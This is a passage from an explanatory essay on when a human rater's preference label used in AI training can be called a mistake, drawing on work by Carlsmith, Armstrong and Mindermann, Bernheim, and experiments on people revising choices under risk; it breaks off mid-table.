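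An example shows what happens if it does make a difference. Suppose the tenant gives 10 points for full completeness and 6 for full friendliness, as the rater did with Summaries C and D. She will read two truthful reports. One describes tenants who lost money by trusting a chatty summary, and reading it lowers the value she places on friendliness by 4 points. The other describes tenants who gave up on a dry summary after two lines, and reading it doubles that value. She then chooses between a fully friendly summary that is half complete and a fully complete one that scores 0.2 for friendliness.

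| Report she reads first | Final value of friendliness | Friendly summary | Complete summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants who lost money | (6 − 4) × 2 = 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 10 + 0.8 = 10.8 |
| Tenants who gave up | (6 × 2) − 4 = 8 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 |

A rater might learn the same facts from a set of reports whichever order she reads them in, but prefer a complete summary after one order and a friendly one after another. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't change her final beliefs, but it could still change her values. We could define her true preference as the one she would have after reading the reports in the best order, but then we would need a reason to call one order best.

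Even small steps can leave a different person judging at the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can change someone gradually. Having coffee with a new acquaintance isn't transformative, and neither is going to dinner afterwards, but decades later a person may have preferences and projects that she couldn't have imagined at the start.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what he calls "idealizing subjectivism", the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He finds the view attractive but sees problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. There are many ways to idealize a person, and they may lead to different values. If she uses her present values to choose among them, the result depends on values that the process was supposed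 to correct. If she uses her idealized values, she needs to know the result before she can choose the process.

Carlsmith concludes that, without some strong assumptions about how people would develop, idealized values can't serve as a privileged and authoritative standard. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value. They can also give weight to what various hypothetical selves would think, but doing so is a choice, and a person can't avoid it by waiting to discover who she would have become. Carlsmith calls this waiting passivity, because at some point she has to decide what sort of person to be.

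### Using only the relevant facts

Many of these objections apply to full information, which most real choices don't need. Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the criticisms of Sobel and Rosati. The tenant could have the lease and a short explanation of any terms she doesn't know in front of her when she compares summaries. She wouldn't need to know physics or experience life as a surgeon, so she would probably remain much the same person.

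Someone has to decide which facts are relevant. A fact might count as relevant if it would change a person's choice, but no one can tell which facts those are without considering many that turn out not to matter. Loeb (1995) points out that if we use only the science of her own day, what is good for her will depend implausibly on the date.

A precise boundary is unnecessary if every sensible way of informing the tenant leads her to the same choice. Summary B's correct notice period is worth 10 points to her, so she will choose B as long as Summary A's friendlier tone is worth less than that. Whichever order she reads the two reports in, friendliness is worth at most 8 points to her. It also matters little whether she learns about the notice period from the clause itself, a diagram or a lawyer, as long as she understands it.

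The same is true of some choices that involve a trade-off. If the friendly summary in the table were only 0.2 complete instead of half complete, it would lose by 10.8 to 6 in one order and by 11.6 to 10 in the other, so the developer wouldn't have to say which order was correct. When it is half complete, the two orders give different winners, and he has no good reason to call either verdict her true preference. He could test this by giving different groups the same facts in different orders and forms, and treating a verdict as settled only if it stays the same across them.

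Contested questions of value will often fail such a test. Suppose raters compare two answers about whether a country should allow assisted dying. Both answers are accurate, but one gives most weight to relieving suffering and the other to protecting people who might feel pressure to die. Raters could spend a month with terminally ill patients who want the choice, or a month with disabled people who fear it. They might learn a great deal from either month and also come to care about different things. There is no neutral amount of time to spend with each group.

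Information would still correct some errors in that debate, such as a false belief about who qualifies under a proposed law. But the raters are no longer judging only what would be good for themselves, so even a successful account of each person's good wouldn't settle how to weigh one person's suffering against another's safety. If 80% of them favour one answer after reading a briefing, the developer has learned how they respond to it, but he would need a separate argument to show that the other 20%, or the same raters a week earlier, were mistaken.

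## Calling a verdict a mistake because the rater misunderstood the answers

A developer who calls a verdict a mistake because it conflicts with the rater's true preference risks the circular reasoning described earlier. In a 2016 article on judging what is good for people who choose inconsistently, Bernheim describes the same problem and a way to avoid it.

A developer can start this circular argument from any of its claims. One developer assumes that the lease rater made a mistake when she picked Summary A. He infers from her later choice of Summary B that she wants accuracy, and he takes this as confirmation that A was a mistake. Another assumes that the lease made her anxious, so he counts B as the mistake and infers from A that she wants a friendly read. Both accounts are consistent, but neither developer has any evidence for his starting assumption.

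### Any label fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They describe a person by two things. Her reward function, R, scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1. Her planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to work out both. Their first theorem is that

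for any π and any R, there is a p such that p(R) = π

The proof uses a planner p that produces π whatever scores it receives. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with any values if nothing constrains the account of how the person decides.

Few people would believe in a planner that ignores values altogether, but other planners cause problems too. Here are three accounts of a rater who picks Summary A.

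| Score for A | Score for B | How she decides | Was picking A a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Takes the higher score | No |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | Takes the lower score | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | Takes A whatever the scores | No, since she values them equally |

The first two accounts give her opposite values and predict the same label.

Scientists normally choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of it. By this measure, the second account is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. A believable account of a real person is long because it has to describe her particular biases as well as her values. An account that says she wants to do exactly what she does is shorter, because it needs little more than a description of her behaviour.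 That account implies that no rater ever makes a mistake.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the believable account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann make their claim only for "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

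A system that chooses the wrong account could serve the person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result about regret, which is how far a system falls short of the best it could have done for someone. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, observing that behaviour can't rule this function out.

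Rival accounts can also be plausible. Bernheim imagines two economists and their daughter, who agree on exactly how people choose but disagree about what is good for them. Similarly, a rater might ignore any summary that doesn't look accurate enough and pick the friendliest of the rest. One developer says the rater wants accuracy and a friendly tone merely catches her eye. Another says she wants friendliness but only notices summaries that look accurate. A third says she wants both and struggles to reconcile them. All three developers would correctly predict every one of her votes.

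### Why more votes do not supply the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the rater in more conditions would not by itself tell the developer what she prefers. When he shows her the lease and she switches to B, he learns one more fact about her behaviour, and he has to explain why she picks A without the lease and B with it. Perhaps she wants accuracy and was misinformed the first time, but both votes also fit the explanation that she wants a friendly read and legal language makes her overcautious.

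Some preferences might not show up in any vote. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a man who splits a sum of money equally with a partner because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole sum, but asking him whether he wants that doesn't help, because he would be responsible for that choice too. Similarly, a rater might always vote for the blunt answer because she would feel guilty about rewarding flattery, even if she would enjoy the flattering answer more when it appeared without her choosing it.

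The developer can't choose between explanations from the rater's behaviour alone. The choice also requires an assumption about what she values or how she decides, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

The theorem doesn't make every assumption equally good. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share many such assumptions. Nearly everyone would reject the idea that the rater always takes the option she likes least. But the theorem does mean that the developer has to state his assumption and defend it, since he can't do either by collecting more votes.

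### Evidence from outside the choice

Bernheim explicitly assumes that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, provided that she correctly understands her options and their consequences. He asks only whether she understood them and does not assume that she has an inner true preference, so he avoids the dispute about the inner rational agent.

In Bernheim's example, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she likes more than apples, so she picks it. Bernheim calls this a characterization failure, because her picture of the options conflicts with information she had. Her choice is a mistake only if she would also have picked the red box in a setting where she didn't have the false belief. If she likes pears more than apples too, she chose the right box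 despite that belief.

Neither condition mentions true preferences, so the definition isn't circular. Anyone can open the yellow box and compare its contents with what Norma says is in it. The observer doesn't need a theory of her memory, or even to know that she expected bananas. He only needs to know that she had forgotten the pears and would have picked the red box if she had remembered them.

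A harder example comes from Bernheim's earlier work with the economist Antonio Rangel. American visitors to London sometimes look only to the left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, although they know which side the British drive on. This is obviously a mistake, but calling it obviously stupid isn't an objective test, so Bernheim would look for evidence that the pedestrian misread the situation. The evidence is that he looked only one way, says he thought it was safe, and waits for the traffic when he looks both ways.

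Regret alone isn't enough to call a verdict a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the apples, she may only have changed her mind about fruit. But if she says "I forgot there were pears in this box", she has identified a false belief that someone can check.

Bernheim's definition doesn't quite fit the lease rater, because she had never seen the lease, whereas Norma had seen the pears. The rater's belief that one month was enough didn't conflict with any information she had, so by that definition she was ignorant rather than mistaken. A developer still has good reason not to learn from her label, because it rests on a false belief about the lease. He should give her the clause if she never had it, but if she had it and misread it, he might instead give her more time or clearer instructions.

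### Questions for the rater

Bernheim suggests asking people factual questions about their options, with answers that someone can verify. For raters, this could become a four-step procedure.

1. After the rater votes, ask what she thinks each answer says, which points mattered to her, and what she believes about them.
2. Check her replies against the text of the answers and against a reliable source, such as the lease.
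3. If she is wrong about something, find out whether it bears on her choice.
4. Discount her label only if it does.

The procedure separates raters who cast the same vote. Each rater below picked Summary A.

| What she says | Is she wrong about the facts? | Does it bear on her choice? | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's notice is enough, and I want a summary I can rely on | Yes | Yes | Discount |
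| B bans pets, so I ruled it out (B doesn't mention pets) | Yes | Yes | Discount |
| One month is enough, but I'd pick A for its tone anyway | Yes | No | Keep |
| A has the notice period wrong, but I'd rather read something friendly | No | – | Keep |

The third rater is only predicting what she would do. The developer can test her prediction by telling her that the period is two months, saying nothing else about either summary, and asking her to choose again. If she still picks A, the false belief made no difference to her choice.

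Discounting a label means no longer treating it as evidence of what the rater wants. It doesn't turn the label into a vote for B, because the second rater might learn that B says nothing about pets and still find A better. She has to choose again before anyone can record her preference.

The developer also shouldn't skip the questions and infer a mistake from the switch alone. Bernheim makes this criticism of a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, who found that people buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. The researchers treated purchases under the tags that included tax as the correct ones. But their own survey of shoppers leaving the store showed that people knew about the tax. Shoppers may have failed to think of it while choosing, as the pedestrian failed to think of the traffic, but the study did not show this. The tags may only have changed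 what they paid attention to. Similarly, if a rater switches to B when the developer prints the notice period in bold, he can't assume she had misread it.

When it is hard to ask about a belief directly, the same content can be presented in a plainer form. Bernheim describes two investments from a study he ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi. One puts in $10 and grows by 6% a day, compounded, for 15 days. The other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same to within a few cents, so someone who will pay more for the second has priced at least one of them oddly. If that person also fails a test on compound interest, there is reason to distrust the price they put on the first. Someone who just adds 6% of $10 each day, for example, would think the first pays $19. A developer could do the same with two versions of a medical answer, one giving a dose per kilogram and the other giving the daily total.

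In the same study, lessons on compound interest improved people's understanding and moved their prices in the right direction, but their decisions were no better overall. The motivational parts of the lessons had changed their behaviour whether or not a higher price was justified. If a course on leases makes raters vote for dry summaries more often, they may likewise have learned to distrust friendly writing rather than to spot errors.

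Sometimes nobody knows the relevant fact yet. Norma has taken a physics test and will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passed. No one can calculate her real chance of passing, but someone can ask what share of her earlier science tests she passed. She says 70%, but the records show 90%. Reminded of this, she will pay $80. Her first price rested on a false memory, so it doesn't show what the ticket was worth to her. Similarly, a rater judging a forecast could answer questions about the evidence behind it.

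### When the answers differ only in tone

Suppose two summaries give the same facts in the same order, including the two months' notice, but one is warm and the other is dry. A rater picks the warm one, and when the developer questions her, she describes both accurately. Under this procedure her verdict stands, even if a panel of lawyers prefers the dry summary or she prefers it herself next week. Her second verdict would stand too, and the developer would have two sound verdicts that disagree.

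A lawyer might object that the rater puts too much weight on tone. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a claim is hard to prove. The paper distinguishes three ways to choose badly: misunderstanding the options, failing to pick the one that best meets one's aims, and having the wrong aims. Its example of the last is the complaint that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks care too little about health. Evidence that these people don't know the risks, or that they care about their health but don't think about the risks, would show that they misunderstand the options, not that they have the wrong aims. If a person knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, there are no more facts to show her.

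A rater's choice about tone can still rest on a false belief. She may think tenants finish warm summaries and give up on dry ones, which a trial with tenants could disprove. She may also have read a sarcastic line as sincere, or thought the summary was for a friend when it was for a court. The developer should ask about such beliefs before concluding that the choice is only a matter of taste.

### How many errors the questions catch

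Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people to test how well checks of understanding work. The experiments used lotteries and sums of money rather than AI answers. In the main one, 999 people each made 20 choices. Some choices were between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, such as $16 or a 50% chance of $30. In others, a guaranteed payment written as a formula, such as 0.5 × $30, replaced the gamble. Since that payment is $15, $16 is the right choice for anyone who wants more money.

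As a check on their understanding, participants filled in a table for each option, giving the chance of every result and what it would pay. About two-thirds of them did this just before each choice. The figures below are for that group's choices between certain sums, scaled to 1,000.

| | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both options described correctly | 745 | 27 |
| At least one error in the description | 149 | 79 |

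People who misdescribed the options chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with about 3% for everyone else, so misunderstanding is a strong warning sign of a mistake. But about a quarter of the wrong choices (27 of 106) came from people who described both options correctly. The researchers suspect that some of them didn't trust their own arithmetic and chose the amount they didn't have to calculate. A rater may also understand both summaries and still choose badly.

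The same figures show why a developer should drop suspect labels rather than reverse them. If these were the developer's labels, 89.4% would be right at the start. Dropping the 228 suspect ones would leave a set that is 96.5% right. Reversing them would lower the share to 82.4%, because it would correct 79 wrong labels but spoil 149 right ones. The researchers would drop those 149 too, since a rater who misunderstood the answers was right only by luck. That seems reasonable, but if raters misunderstand difficult answers more often, the remaining labels will come mostly from easy ones.

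The timing of the questions also matters. People who filled in the tables after making all their choices picked the smaller sum 24% of the time, compared with 11% of the time for those who filled them in first. Asking first seems to make people choose more carefully, though they had also practised with the tables by then. A developer who wants better labels should probably ask before the vote. If he wants to know how ordinary raters go wrong, he should ask afterwards, though some may have forgotten what they were thinking.

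A researcher can't solve the problem by asking raters about every feature of the answers. Different raters care about different features, and some are hard to put into a question, such as how disappointed someone expects to be. If the researcher discounts a rater's label because she is wrong about subletting, which she doesn't care about, he discards a valid label.

Bernheim and colleagues also tried two broader checks on the real gambles. In one, they took low confidence as a sign of a bad choice. In the other, they looked for a pattern of choices that also appears in tasks where it is clearly an error. They applied both checks to participants' caution. Participants chose the certain sum about three-quarters of the time, even though the gamble was worth more on average in half the cases.

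The two checks gave opposite results. People took the safer option 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50 out of 100 and 78% of the time otherwise, which suggests that taking the gamble was the error. But they also favoured the "safe" option when both payments were certain and choosing it cost them money, which suggests that caution was the error. The tables supported neither conclusion. People who had described the gambles correctly were slightly more cautious than those who hadn't.

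Further experiments showed what had gone wrong. When 600 new participants explained why they weren't fully confident about a gamble, their main reason pointed to a flaw in how they had decided in only 22% of cases. In half the cases, their main reason was that the option they had chosen was risky. The matching pattern came largely from people who mistook the certain payments for gambles. They chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, while people who saw that there was no risk chose it 53% of the time.

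Both results matter for AI training. A rater who reports low confidence may find two answers almost equally good, which is no reason to discard her vote. Raters who favour long answers to arithmetic questions, where length adds nothing, may still be right to favour long answers about grief. Asking a rater what she believes is a narrower check than measuring her confidence or testing for a bias towards length, but when it exposes an error, the developer knows what the error is.

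### Ranking answers only when every verdict agrees

After the developer has discounted every label that rests on a misunderstanding, the remaining ones may still conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for this situation. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They write this as

x P* y if and only if y is never chosen when x is available

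"Never" covers only the admissible conditions, meaning those in which her choices deserve to count.

In the example below, one rater judges two pairs of summaries under five conditions. In every condition, she correctly describes the contents of the summaries and the lease. The first pair is the original one, in which summary A is friendly but wrong about the notice period. The summaries in the second pair are both accurate and differ only in tone.

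| Condition | Summary A or B | Warm or dry |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 14 beside the summaries | B | Warm |
| The same, with the summaries in the opposite order | B | Warm |
| The whole lease, with no time limit | B | Dry |
| A critique of both summaries | B | Dry |
| The next day, with clause 14 again | B | Warm |

The rule ranks B above A because she never picks A. It doesn't rank the warm and dry summaries, although she votes for the warm one three times and the dry one twice. It leaves open which is better for her rather than treating them as equally good, and her two votes for the dry summary are not mistakes.

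Bernheim justifies using the unanimity rule, rather than, say, a majority of conditions, by setting three requirements. First, the ranking must have no cycles. Second, if someone never picks one option when another is available, the other must count as better. Third, if she picks an option in an admissible condition, nothing else on offer there may count as better, because the developer has already removed every choice he could show to be a mistake. Only the unanimity rule meets all three. If she never picks A when B is available, the second requirement makes B better, but if she picks A over B even once, the third forbids calling B better. A majority rule would break the third requirement by overruling her two votes for the dry summary.

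The protection against circles can fail with raters because they usually see only two answers at a time. A rater might always pick a first answer over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. The developer can break such a loop by sometimes showing all three together. The rater would then have to pick one, and the answer that had always beaten it in pairs would no longer count as better.

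The rule leaves many pairs unranked; its inventors acknowledge that it is "not universally discerning". It is also sensitive to accidental choices. If a rater who truly prefers B picks A by accident 5% of the time, she will choose B in all five of five conditions only 77% of the time, and in all twenty of twenty conditions only 36% of the time. Testing her in more conditions can remove rankings but never add one. Since real raters make such mistakes, a developer would have to repeat each condition and allow for some noise, which already weakens the rule's "never".

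Bernheim can sometimes recover part of a ranking by measuring how much a person values something. In one of his examples, the lowest price a man will accept for his football tickets varies between $50 and $60 depending on how someone asks, so using them is worth at least $50 and at most $60 to him. Suppose a warm tone is worth between 3 and 6 points to the rater across the admissible conditions, and completeness is worth 10. A warm summary is then better than a dry, complete one if it leaves out less than 30% of the content, and worse if it leaves out more than 60%. Between 30% and 60%, the two summaries can't be ranked.

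A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't specify which conditions count, so someone has to decide. If the developer adds the rater's original two minutes without the lease, when she picked A, then A and B become unranked as well. If he drops the two conditions in which she chose the dry summary, the warm one wins unanimously, and if he drops the other three, the dry one does.

Bernheim answers that an analyst may exclude choices made under a given condition for any reason that rests on evidence, as long as he states the reason so that others can judge it. He imagines a man who knows nothing about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would lead him to save 10% of his income. If an adviser explained the consequences without recommending anything, and made sure he understood, he would save 8%. Only the last choice should count,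 because the man didn't understand his options in the other two conditions. By the same reasoning, a developer should exclude a vote that follows a critique if the rater misunderstood the critique, and include it otherwise.

A tired rater who describes both summaries correctly is still a difficult case. She hasn't misunderstood anything, so her vote can block a ranking that all her other votes support. The developer may feel that her tiredness should disqualify the vote. He could probably show that tired raters misread clauses about a notice period, but he would have no such evidence for judgments of tone. If he excludes the vote anyway because it disagrees with the rest, his reasoning is circular again. He can guard against this by listing the conditions under which votes will count, with a reason for each exclusion, before he sees any votes.

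## Calling a verdict a mistake because the rater would take it back

A rater can describe two summaries correctly and still decide later that she chose badly. Suppose she thinks length shouldn't matter when two summaries say the same thing. The developer shows her ten such pairs that she judged last week, and in nine of them she picked the longer summary. She may say that she must like long summaries after all, or she may be annoyed with herself and ask to change her votes. She knew what every summary said, so there was no characterization failure. But if she asks to change her votes, the developer has a different reason to call them mistakes.

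On this standard, a judgment is a mistake if the rater takes it back once she sees how it conflicts with something else she accepts. The developer doesn't have to assume she has a hidden true preference or claim to know better than she does.

### Savage changes his answer

In the early 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage was working out rules for rational choice when the economist Maurice Allais challenged him with two choices. In Savage's version, the first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Like many people, Savage took the certain $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2.5 million in the second.

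Savage's answers broke one of his own rules, which economists call independence. If two options pay the same in some event, that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. He saw the conflict when he redrew the options as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, riskier option | $0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
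| Second choice, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes. If those tickets are ignored, the two choices are identical, so someone who follows the rule takes the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Savage decided he preferred the safer one and changed his second answer. He wrote in 1954 that preferences are subjective and so in one sense can't be wrong, but that he had "corrected an error" by changing his. He made the change after seeing how his two answers related to each other, without learning any new facts about the gambles.

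The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa later proposed a general test, under which a choice is irrational for a person if an analysis of it would embarrass her and make her want to change it. If she understands the analysis and stands by her choice, the choice is rational for her, even if it breaks a rule that economists favour. The same behaviour can therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*.

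### Accepting a rule, breaking it and looking again

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) applied this idea in a three-step experiment with 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University.

In the first step, participants considered six rules for choosing between gambles. Coloured circles stood for gambles whose details they didn't know. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chooses black over grey and grey over white also gets black over white. Under the menu rule, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, someone who picks black from three options should still pick it when one of the other two is no longer available. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and their payment could depend on that decision.

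Participants also saw the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity picks white over black for someone who chose black over grey and grey over white. Hardly anyone has a reason to want that, so people who accept it are probably confused or agreeing to whatever the experimenter offers.

In the second step, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many modelled on earlier experiments in which people often broke these rules. In the third step, the computer showed them each rule they had accepted and then broken, next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

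On average, about 85% of participants accepted each real rule and about 10% accepted each opposite. Accepting a rule didn't help people keep to it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| What people did about a broken rule | Real rules (468 cases) | Opposite rules (124 cases) |
|---|---|---|
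| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left both as they were | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people saw as mistakes, and the 13% as cases where accepting the rule was the mistake. They don't conclude that breaking these rules is always an error.

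The 37% are hard to interpret, because these people said they wanted to follow a rule and kept choices that broke it. Some may have been tired. People left 31% of conflicts alone the first time they reviewed a given rule and 40% the last time, though that difference could be chance. But in a second version of the experiment, turning down a rule cost $1, so people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to review. In that version, the share they left alone rose from 33% the first time to 65% the last.

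The averages also combine rules with very different results. People changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the menu rule but in only 34% of conflicts with independence, the rule in Savage's example. They left 47% of the conflicts with independence unresolved, so Savage's response to Allais was not the usual one.

### Two follow-ups from 2026

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reran the original analysis and got the same results. They then corrected for people who broke many rules being counted many times, and compared each rule with its opposite. People were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the real rule than its opposite only for transitivity and the menu rule.

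This doesn't show that people stood by their choices when they broke the other four rules. One of those rules, consistency, requires the same answer when the same pair of gambles comes up twice. People corrected 79% of their breaches of consistency, but they broke the opposite rule only seven times, which leaves few cases for comparison.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the menu rule. This time 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Participants who had accepted and broken the rule let most of their breaches stand, correcting 21% on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is in the same direction as before, but the original figures by the same measure were 71% and 17%.

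Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design made the rules look too good. A sensible rule may seem more attractive next to its silly opposite, and the word "rule" may suggest that good choosers obey it. In their main experiment, with 237 people at the University of Bonn, they left out the opposite rules and called the four real ones "choice assistants". Everyone, including people who had turned a rule down, could review every choice and saw all the choices relevant to a rule together. The display also made it easier to see reasons for breaking a rule, such as avoiding the regret of missing a large prize.

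Average acceptance was 61%, ranging from 40% to 83% depending on the rule. Herweg and colleagues called a breach a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the breaches that fit either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

Much of the apparent contradiction between the two experiments comes from whom they counted. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had turned a rule down at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule (from 73% to 43% for transitivity). Someone who never accepted a rule has nothing to take back, so by this standard her breach is not a mistake. But the 70% then partly measures how many people reject the rules, rather than how many stand by a choice that conflicts with a rule they accept. It may also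 include people who just wanted to finish, since anyone who turned down a rule, broke it and then changed nothing counts as having broken it intentionally.

In both 2026 studies, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. The rates were 18% and 19% for the menu rule in Bayle and colleagues' study, and 41% and 39% across the four rules in Herweg and colleagues'. In both, people's willingness to take a choice back depended heavily on the rule. Their results differ on transitivity, although in Bonn, mistakes and intentional breaches were about equally common among people who had accepted it at the start.

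### Reconsidering a retirement plan

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without first asking them to accept any rules. They presented the same choice in several ways. For example, one version might show a gamble in two stages, and another might show it in one stage with the chances already multiplied out. Students whose answers differed saw both on screen, with a question about whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Those who said no could change either answer, change both, or decide after all to leave them as they were.

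Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and did it all again. Their answers conflicted in 22.4% of possible cases at the start of the first session and 8.4% at the end of the second. But one kind of conflict, in which students chose differently depending on whether the choice was part of a plan that included an earlier option they had passed up, had a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some students may really have thought the earlier option mattered.

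The researchers also asked students why they had revised their answers. In 45.7% of cases students said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies in favour of the rules, because thinking may have helped students understand their own preferences. But a student whose preferences had changed would also give the second reply, and her first answer wouldn't have been a mistake when she gave it. Students revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs they saw, but they said they had made a mistake in only roughly a fifth of all the conflicting pairs.

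### Whether taking a choice back proves it was wrong

People may revise a choice to please whoever points out the conflict. Savage had a different motive, since breaking a rule in his own theory would have been awkward. A student in a laboratory may assume that the researcher knows the right answer.

The experiments include several safeguards against this. Nielsen and Rehbeck used the same neutral wording for real and opposite rules, let participants drop the rule instead of changing the choice, and sometimes paid them according to the revised choice, so giving in could cost them money. In addition, 46% of participants were willing to give up $1 for the chance to revise their choices under at least one rule, which suggests that many wanted to make corrections.

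Benjamin and colleagues asked students to review some pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, so a request to look again isn't enough to make people revise. But when answers conflicted, students read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question and the other option in another. That may have hinted that something was wrong, and students got no such hint when their answers agreed.

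The opposite rules are a better check because they show how often people change a choice to fit a rule they have little reason to follow.

| Experiment | Changed to fit the real rule | Changed to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, six rules, laboratory | 47% | 20% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, independence only, online | 31% | 31% |
| Bayle and colleagues, menu rule only, online | 21% | 7% |

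(The last row averages over people and the others over breaches, so the levels aren't strictly comparable.) In the second experiment, which had 500 participants, people were as willing to revise towards a bad rule as towards a good one. Those revisions are no evidence that the original choices were wrong. People who changed their choices to fit independence responded faster than people who dropped it, taking 28 seconds against 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick response may reflect a strong preference for the rule, but it may also mean that agreeing was the easiest way to finish.

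Deference can't be the whole explanation, however, because many people will disagree with an expert if they have a reason to. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against Savage's rule after they made choices like those Allais devised, and few changed their answers. According to Herweg and colleagues, two recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse, which met modern experimental standards, support that result.

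The standard can also miss mistakes, because people sometimes stand by a choice that is plainly worse. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered these two gambles, among others.

| Prize | $0.50 | $4 | $13 | $16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 21% | – | 18% | 61% |
| Second gamble | 1% | 19% | – | 80% |

The second gamble is worth $1.36 more on average and gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum. Thirty-two people accepted a rule that requires choosing the second gamble but picked the first. When they saw the conflict, eight switched gambles, seven dropped the rule and 17 kept both the rule and their choice. The 24 who kept the first gamble are unlikely to have had good reasons for preferring it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice that they have broken a rule when it is complicated. If so, a rater who stands by her vote after a long explanation may not have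 understood the explanation.

A revision may also not last. The students who attended both of Benjamin's sessions averaged 1.1 circular sets of choices at the start of the first session and 0.1 by the end. When they chose afresh a few weeks later, they averaged 0.8, so revising their earlier answers had not taught them to choose very differently.

The delayed session also tests whether revision brings people closer to a settled view. If students were only removing conflicts to satisfy the computer, their final answers needn't have agreed between sessions any more than their first answers did. The first answers matched 68.1% of the time and the final ones 72.2%. The increase is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and more than a quarter of the final answers still differed.

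### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the same standard to public policy in *Nudge* (2008), arguing that governments and employers should arrange choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A default pension plan meets this standard if the employees it enrols are glad of it.

Sunstein later acknowledged that the criterion doesn't always give one answer. It works well when people already know what they want, like a driver who types an address into a navigation system. He thought it could also work for people who want help with self-control. But if someone would be content with either of two defaults, or if a default shapes what she later wants, her approval doesn't show which default was better for her.

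Sugden replied that people may have no settled judgment even when they seem to have a self-control problem. Joe, from the cafeteria example, would take back his choice of cake when looking in the mirror but not when standing in the queue. A planner who asks him only at the mirror will hear that the cake was a mistake, but that answer depends on the planner's choice of when to ask.

Sunstein could answer that some people do have settled judgments, which we can find by asking in several places and at different times. But the planner has to do the asking, and the Cornell results suggest that many answers will be different a few weeks later, even after careful review.

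### Asking the lease rater to look again

Suppose the lease rater has told the developer that a summary must get dates and sums of money right, whatever its tone. She then picks Summary A. He shows her the termination clause, her rule, and her vote on one screen and asks which of them, if any, she wants to change.

| What she does | What he can conclude |
|---|---|
| Changes her vote to B | By her own account, the first vote was a mistake |
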